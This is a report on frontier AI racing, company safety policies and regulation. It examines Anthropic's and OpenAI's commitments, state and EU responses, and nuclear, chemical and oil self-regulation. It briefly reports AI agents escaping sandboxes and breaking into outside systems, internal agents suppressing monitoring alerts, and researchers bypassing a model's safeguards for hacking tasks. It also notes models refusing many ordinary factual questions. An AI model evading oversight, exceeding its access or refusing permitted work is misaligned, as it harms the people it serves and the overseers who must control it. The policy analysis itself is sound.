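*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate the gains from racing, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a well-informed player might prefer to hold back out of self-interest.

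In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and earn more money. Unsafe choices built up a private risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

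People facing a 90% risk did not play more safely than those facing 60%, as the researchers had predicted they would. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice, and people tended to answer an unsafe choice with an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also took more risks, although this result was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

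A rival's safe choice made players more likely to switch to safe development. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the original hypotheses failed, and the players were not running companies. Still, a habit of copying the opponent could support a race either toward safety or away from it.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The best-documented case of competition changing a safety policy is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever others did, and to pause if it could not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals, and a list of more demanding measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but will not promise to take alone.

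Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risks from its models were low, but they did not show high risks either, so a pause might not persuade anyone else to act. The company also could not achieve some of the security that its old policy implied. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require government help.

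The new policy includes three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could speed up AI research so much that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has or will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
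- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match their overall safety and delay until it does.
- If a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A developer can easily escape the promise to delay along with careful rivals, because a single careless rival cancels it. The promise to copy better safeguards takes effect more readily, but its cost limit excludes the measures that competition is most likely to discourage.

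Karnofsky (2026), who led the change, gave a more personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the old policy had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because acknowledging such abilities could have forced the company to pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Admitting to this pressure does not flatter his employer, so his account is fairly good evidence that a burdensome promise can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it.

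Karnofsky disagreed with part of the official argument, however. He thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the race as a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both firms would welcome an agreement they could trust. But a firm that thinks unprotected models cause no losses would expect to earn 9 if both adopt safeguards and 10 if neither does. It would turn down even a perfectly enforced agreement, so only customers, courts or governments could change its mind.

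### Was the revision a mistake?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Williams and Freund set out arguments on both sides, though the views are their own. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted attention, and keeping it would have sent a credible warning, but a report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway would do neither.

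They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open. They argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could have made less demanding commitments unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

Williams and Freund, by contrast, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to see it more positively, though they thought its overall effect would depend on what Anthropic and its rivals did next.

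They also point out that the old pledge was never absolute. From 2024, an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it is clearly ahead.

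The revision weakens Anthropic's pledge, even though the old version allowed an exception. The two versions might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, but the company expects to lack this information in many cases, and when it is unsure, the new default favours carrying on.

Anthropic later softened the change slightly. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where its promises about competitors do not apply, but still leaves the decision to Anthropic.

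### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to let it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

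The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than that company's. If that company weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own further.

The condition about overall risk is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already get weapons advice from an unprotected model, another model with weak filters may add little risk. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. Each company could also argue that it adds only a small amount of risk, even when the total risk is large.

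The 2025 clause differs greatly from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Askell and colleagues recount that OpenAI promised in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI could consistently hold both positions, because the charter dealt with a careful rival and the clause with a careless one. But only the clause applies to a situation that a company is likely to face soon.

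### Signs of a race to the top

Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would lead AI companies to compete on safety, and it counts its rivals' safety frameworks and filters on weapons-related content as successes of that policy. The filters are weak evidence of the policy's influence, though, because the companies' models may have become dangerous enough to need them at about the same time.

In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework, published only about two months earlier, partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Companies do not usually volunteer that they borrowed from a competitor, so these acknowledgements are good evidence that safety ideas spread between rivals.

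In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

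The exercise showed that fierce competitors can cooperate on safety. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety tests. This cooperation was fairly easy, though, because the models were already on sale, so neither company risked having to delay a launch because of what its rival found.

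Buyers who want safety could do more to speed adoption, as in the two-firm game, but they mostly want protection for themselves. Cohere's framework, for example, mostly covers risks to its business customers. A bank has much more reason to pay for a model that does not leak its data than for one that refuses to help terrorists.

Some customers prefer less safety. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and X's users asked Grok for the images that caused its scandal. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic has to deal with customers' complaints about its weapons filters and requests for exemptions. Customer demand therefore seems likely to improve reliability and data security, but not protection against catastrophes that would mostly harm other people.

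### Signs of a race to the bottom

Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's clause are the clearest signs of a race to the bottom, because both companies wrote that rivals' behaviour could affect their own safeguards. The Future of Life Institute counted four weakened or voided pause pledges. That count is consistent with Williams and Freund's fear that others would follow Anthropic, but it does not show that the other three companies acted because of Anthropic.

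The evidence on existing safeguards is less gloomy. Anthropic kept its weapons filters when it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI later expanded its monitoring at considerable expense. The commitments that companies have weakened or dropped are mostly promises about the future, especially promises to stop while others continued.

The two kinds of race therefore seem to affect different practices. Companies can copy a report, a test or a narrow filter without falling far behind, and can advertise it to customers and governments. A long pause could lose a company far more than it saves, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pause first. This would explain how the industry could adopt more safety practices while becoming less willing to promise a long pause.

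### OpenAI's lone pause

OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work in August 2026 counts against a strict version of the race to the bottom. Anthropic had just argued that it did not need to pause its own most capable models, and Axios reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore had an obvious commercial reason to continue. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

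He could reasonably reply that two weeks is not significant, and that the break-in at Hugging Face did more to cause the pause than any policy. In terms of the two-firm game, the break-in probably raised the loss OpenAI expected from weak safeguards. A firm that expects to lose 6 instead of 2 without safeguards would adopt them even if they reduced its sales by 3. Competition may still have kept the pause short and partial.

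The pause is not much evidence of a race to the top either. Anthropic's own partial pause followed dangerous behaviour in its tests, and the company did not say it was matching OpenAI. Its policy did not require a matching pause, because the promise to delay along with careful rivals applies only if all the relevant rivals are careful, and the promise to copy a better safeguard does not require a delay.

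Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that how long such safety efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. A pause of a few weeks after a serious incident doesn't show whether a company would pause for a year if safety required it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much restraint by one company would achieve. In the model, three companies choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the gains all three hope for. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their joint gains,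 they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%.

If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls by much less. This is roughly what happened in August, but it is weak evidence for the model because Anthropic had its own incidents to respond to. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, not findings. The gap between the two speeds is still useful for judging scale, since OpenAI's two-week pause was only about 1% of it.

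### An agreement among rivals

If one company's restraint achieves little, companies can instead agree to act together. Axios described the companies' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma, and the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to help them escape it. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it calls for four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

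The accord could help with practices that a company hesitates to adopt alone, because all six companies made the same promises on the same day. Outside audits could also build trust by showing each company what its rivals are doing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that expects to gain from cheating would still gain after signing, unless a bad audit drove away customers or led to a lawsuit.

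The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so it doesn't address slowing down, the most expensive form of restraint. Gan calculates that even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the chance of catastrophe in his model would fall only from 75% to about 54% while they kept racing. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but in general a company can pass its audits and still have the same reason to hurry.

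## What prompts regulators to act

Unlike the White House accord, laws can carry penalties. But governments tend to pass and enforce them in bursts, often after years of inaction. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies disasters to explain these bursts. John Kingdon, another political scientist, put more weight on people who already have a solution and are waiting for a chance to get it adopted.

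### Focusing events and policy windows

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It affects a particular place or group, and it may be only a sign of worse harm to come. The public hears of it at about the same time as policymakers, so officials and companies have no head start in deciding how to explain it. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events mobilise people to fix the failures they reveal, and that their effects vary between policy areas.

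Kingdon's theory, published in 1984, involves three processes that develop mostly independently. People come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. Specialists work on proposals, often for years. And elections, public opinion and changes of personnel alter what politicians are willing to do. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Disasters and elections can both open one.

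Birkland built on Kingdon's work, but their accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If focusing events matter most, we would expect regulators to act soon after a harmful event and to write rules that address the harm it revealed. If Kingdon is right, a bad accident may lead to no regulation when no proposal is ready, while a mild surprise may lead to a major law. We would also expect that law to look much like proposals that existed before the policy window opened.

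An accident can prompt lawmakers to act on proposals they have debated for years. The US Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, drawing on earlier bills.

Kingdon's theory is harder to refute, because anyone can look back at a new law and find an open policy window. The most useful evidence is therefore what people wrote before the triggering event. The theory has also struggled to explain why policies on the agenda often stay the same for years, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

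### Incidents and existing powers

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. The leak helps explain the timing of the order, but most of the complaints had applied since ChatGPT launched. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

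American states reacted to the Hugging Face break-in almost as quickly. Thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed its role, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served one in September.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are old and very broad legal claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up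 any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but OpenAI had missed weeks of warnings from its own network.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that some of its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Citing it may give other companies another reason not to disclose similar problems.

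The European Commission moved more slowly. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

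The companies may have a defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts some research. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during a test but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this interpretation yet.

### Laws that began as older proposals

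Researchers disagree about how general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, came under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and largely ignored the underlying models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also describes ChatGPT's launch as a surprise that led to significant changes in the Act.

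In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) objects that the work had started earlier. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired meetings of EU governments, suggested separate treatment for such systems that November, and France developed a proposal in 2022. Uuk helped shape these rules and so has an interest in this version, but Agence Europe reported at the time that member states discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

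The strictest rules came later, however. The European Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023, and in December negotiators agreed on extra duties for the models that pose the greatest risks to society. Much as Kingdon would expect, ChatGPT seems to have made an existing proposal more urgent and stricter, and no accident was needed.

California's first attempt, a bill called SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. Its main requirements, listed in Wharton's *SB 53*, included outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

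The same month, Newsom asked three academics for advice. Their working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. Newsom signed SB 53, which contains versions of all three, in September 2025. The new bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that Newsom would sign. A proposal was ready in 2024, but there wasn't the political will to enact it until 2025, when it was much weaker.

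New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating the maximums down to $1 million and $3 million.

The Grok image scandal probably led to one new EU rule. On 7 May 2026, about four months after the scandal, negotiators agreed to ban AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the Council of the EU. The ban closely matches the harm in the scandal, but negotiators were able to add it to a package already under discussion, which was meant to simplify the AI Act and also delayed its rules for high-risk systems.

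### Washington's response to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this triggered President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the administration had postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

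The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry pushed for 14.

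The order extended an existing practice of early access. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been letting a government testing centre examine their models before release since 2024.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted much more harshly after Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and got it to do hacking tasks. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, and in return Anthropic agreed to look for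 security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

The trigger was at most a near miss. Officials disclosed no specific threat, and Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. Politics may also have played a part, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since the spring. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

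The legal basis also looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet applied its restriction to foreigners everywhere. A company also probably doesn't "export" a model by answering a foreigner's question, since the user never receives the model.

| Case | What came first | Time to action | Source of the content |
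|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Incident: a data leak | 10 days | Existing privacy law |
| General-purpose models in the AI Act | Prepared proposal, then ChatGPT | About a year from ChatGPT's launch to the final deal | Drafts from 2021 and 2022, made stricter |
| SB 53 | Prepared proposal | A year after the SB 1047 veto | A weakened SB 1047 and an expert report |
| RAISE Act | Prepared proposal | No clear trigger | A bill that the governor weakened |
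| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Incident: the Grok scandal | About 4 months | A new clause in an existing package |
| US early-access order | New capability: Mythos | About 2 months | Existing voluntary testing |
| Commerce Department order | Near miss: a way round safeguards | Probably days | Export-control law |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Incident: the break-in | 118 days after disclosure | General business and nuisance law |
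| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents at both companies | About 3 months | The AI Act |

Most of these incidents led officials to use powers they already had, but most of the new laws came from proposals that predated any obvious trigger. The difference makes sense because an attorney general or an agency can act alone, while passing a law requires a majority. Birkland's account fits the speed of enforcement quite well, and Kingdon's fits the content of legislation.

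The pattern may not last, because Congress already had several related bills before it in early December, less than five months after the break-in. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The table also leaves out incidents that regulators did not act on, so it cannot show how often incidents lead to action.

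### From voluntary practice to legal duty

SB 53 requires a practice that leading developers had already adopted. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company still chooses its own safeguards. Because companies are legally bound by what they publish, they have a reason to keep their commitments but also to word them vaguely.

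The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
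|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

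Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Wharton's summary of SB 53 says companies must report loss of control. KQED says they must report an incident only if it killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and that OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in. The statute supports KQED on loss of control. However, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to produce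 that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether this exception applied.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The gap in California's law therefore seems to result more from the compromises made in 2025 than from lawmakers failing to foresee such an event.

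On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU code specifies. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the law appears to have brought a related subject back into its official policies.

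OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. This separation makes it easier for readers to check compliance, but it may also make the extra practices harder for a regulator to enforce.

### Acting early or waiting for harm

People who want early rules argue that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so fines and compensation would come too late. Bommasani and colleagues add that policymakers can get evidence from simulations, red-teaming and the history of other technologies, not only from observed harm. They warn that early choices about a technology are often hard to change later.

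The argument for waiting is that nobody knows enough to write good rules. The EU's first draft did not cover general-purpose models, and SB 53 did not cover the break-in that happened within seven months of the law taking effect. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as risky as those the bill covered. The James Madison Institute fears that any power to review models will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

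The Fable 5 shutdown gives this fear some support. But the Commerce Department shut down the model by stretching an old law and did not need a new AI law. Refusing to write rules in advance did not protect Anthropic from arbitrary treatment, because it left officials with no agreed procedure when they faced a sudden scare, and they improvised one in secret. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in August Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the administration would not publish its framework for reviewing models.

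Governments can settle procedures early, because they depend less on predicting which danger will appear. The Atlantic Council article recommends that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a model, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds for review while keeping the tests themselves classified, as the government long did when it controlled encryption exports.

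Definitions and technical thresholds are more likely to be wrong at first, so they should be easier to change. The EU can update its code without reopening the AI Act, and California's technology department can recommend new definitions to legislators. A good first change would be to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include near misses. Those reports would give regulators better evidence before anyone is hurt and help them find out which early rules were mistaken.

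## How nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil and software organised safety after disasters

Some industries have set up their own safety bodies after a disaster, partly because regulators often know less about a technology than the companies they oversee. One of these bodies seems to have worked well, while others achieved much less. The differences help show whether AI developers could police one another.

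### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That October a presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones. In December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies had realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all.

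The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, describes how INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 inspectors. About a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. Their work included watching operators handle simulated emergencies.

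INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal, 2010).

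Sites with good grades also pay lower insurance premiums. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover.

INPO needed almost a decade to establish its authority. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them. INPO had no legal power to close the plant, but its concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

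According to INPO's part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO still keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. But if a company breaks a federal rule and does not report it, INPO still makes sure the NRC finds out.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, so the same reactor could produce about 50% more electricity. Radiation exposure and emergency shutdowns also fell. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every nuclear operator joined and the NRC tightened its own rules as well. INPO also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid. INPO began special inspections for this type of damage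 the following year.

A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, so it is safer and earns more. This gave nuclear companies an advantage that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash studied such programmes in several industries and found that they appeared only where citizens and governments thought an industry was unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

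Members of the association had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified actions but not results, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by, for example, using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

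In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme and owned about a third of the plants. The other companies were the comparison group.

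King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. A second analysis, which compared companies with their own past, found no significant difference, but it is less informative because it relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

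The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

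The evidence on accidents is more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that joining Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. This estimate assumes that pressure from regulators over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise affect accidents. That is questionable, because a company under such pressure may run its plants more carefully in general. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

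From 2005, the association required members to get certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The auditors certified companies' management systems, which can be well documented while doing little to reduce emissions or accidents.

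The programme probably did help companies' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the companies had set up their own regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them without solving the underlying problem.

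The industry's own figures are inconclusive. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017. But emissions intensity can fall while total emissions rise, and the council did not compare its members with other companies.

### Offshore oil: rules first, then an industry centre

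On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the resulting oil spill was the worst in American waters.

BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that BP had concentrated on personal injuries and neglected the failures of equipment and procedures that lead to disasters. On Deepwater Horizon, a survey a few weeks before the blowout found that 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

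The government acted before the industry did, requiring offshore operators in October 2010 to have a safety management system. Operators had to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment, train staff and audit the results. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, had published the standard behind the rule as voluntary guidance in 1993, and in 2009 the government had proposed making parts of it compulsory. A 2013 revision of the rule gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required audits by accredited outsiders.

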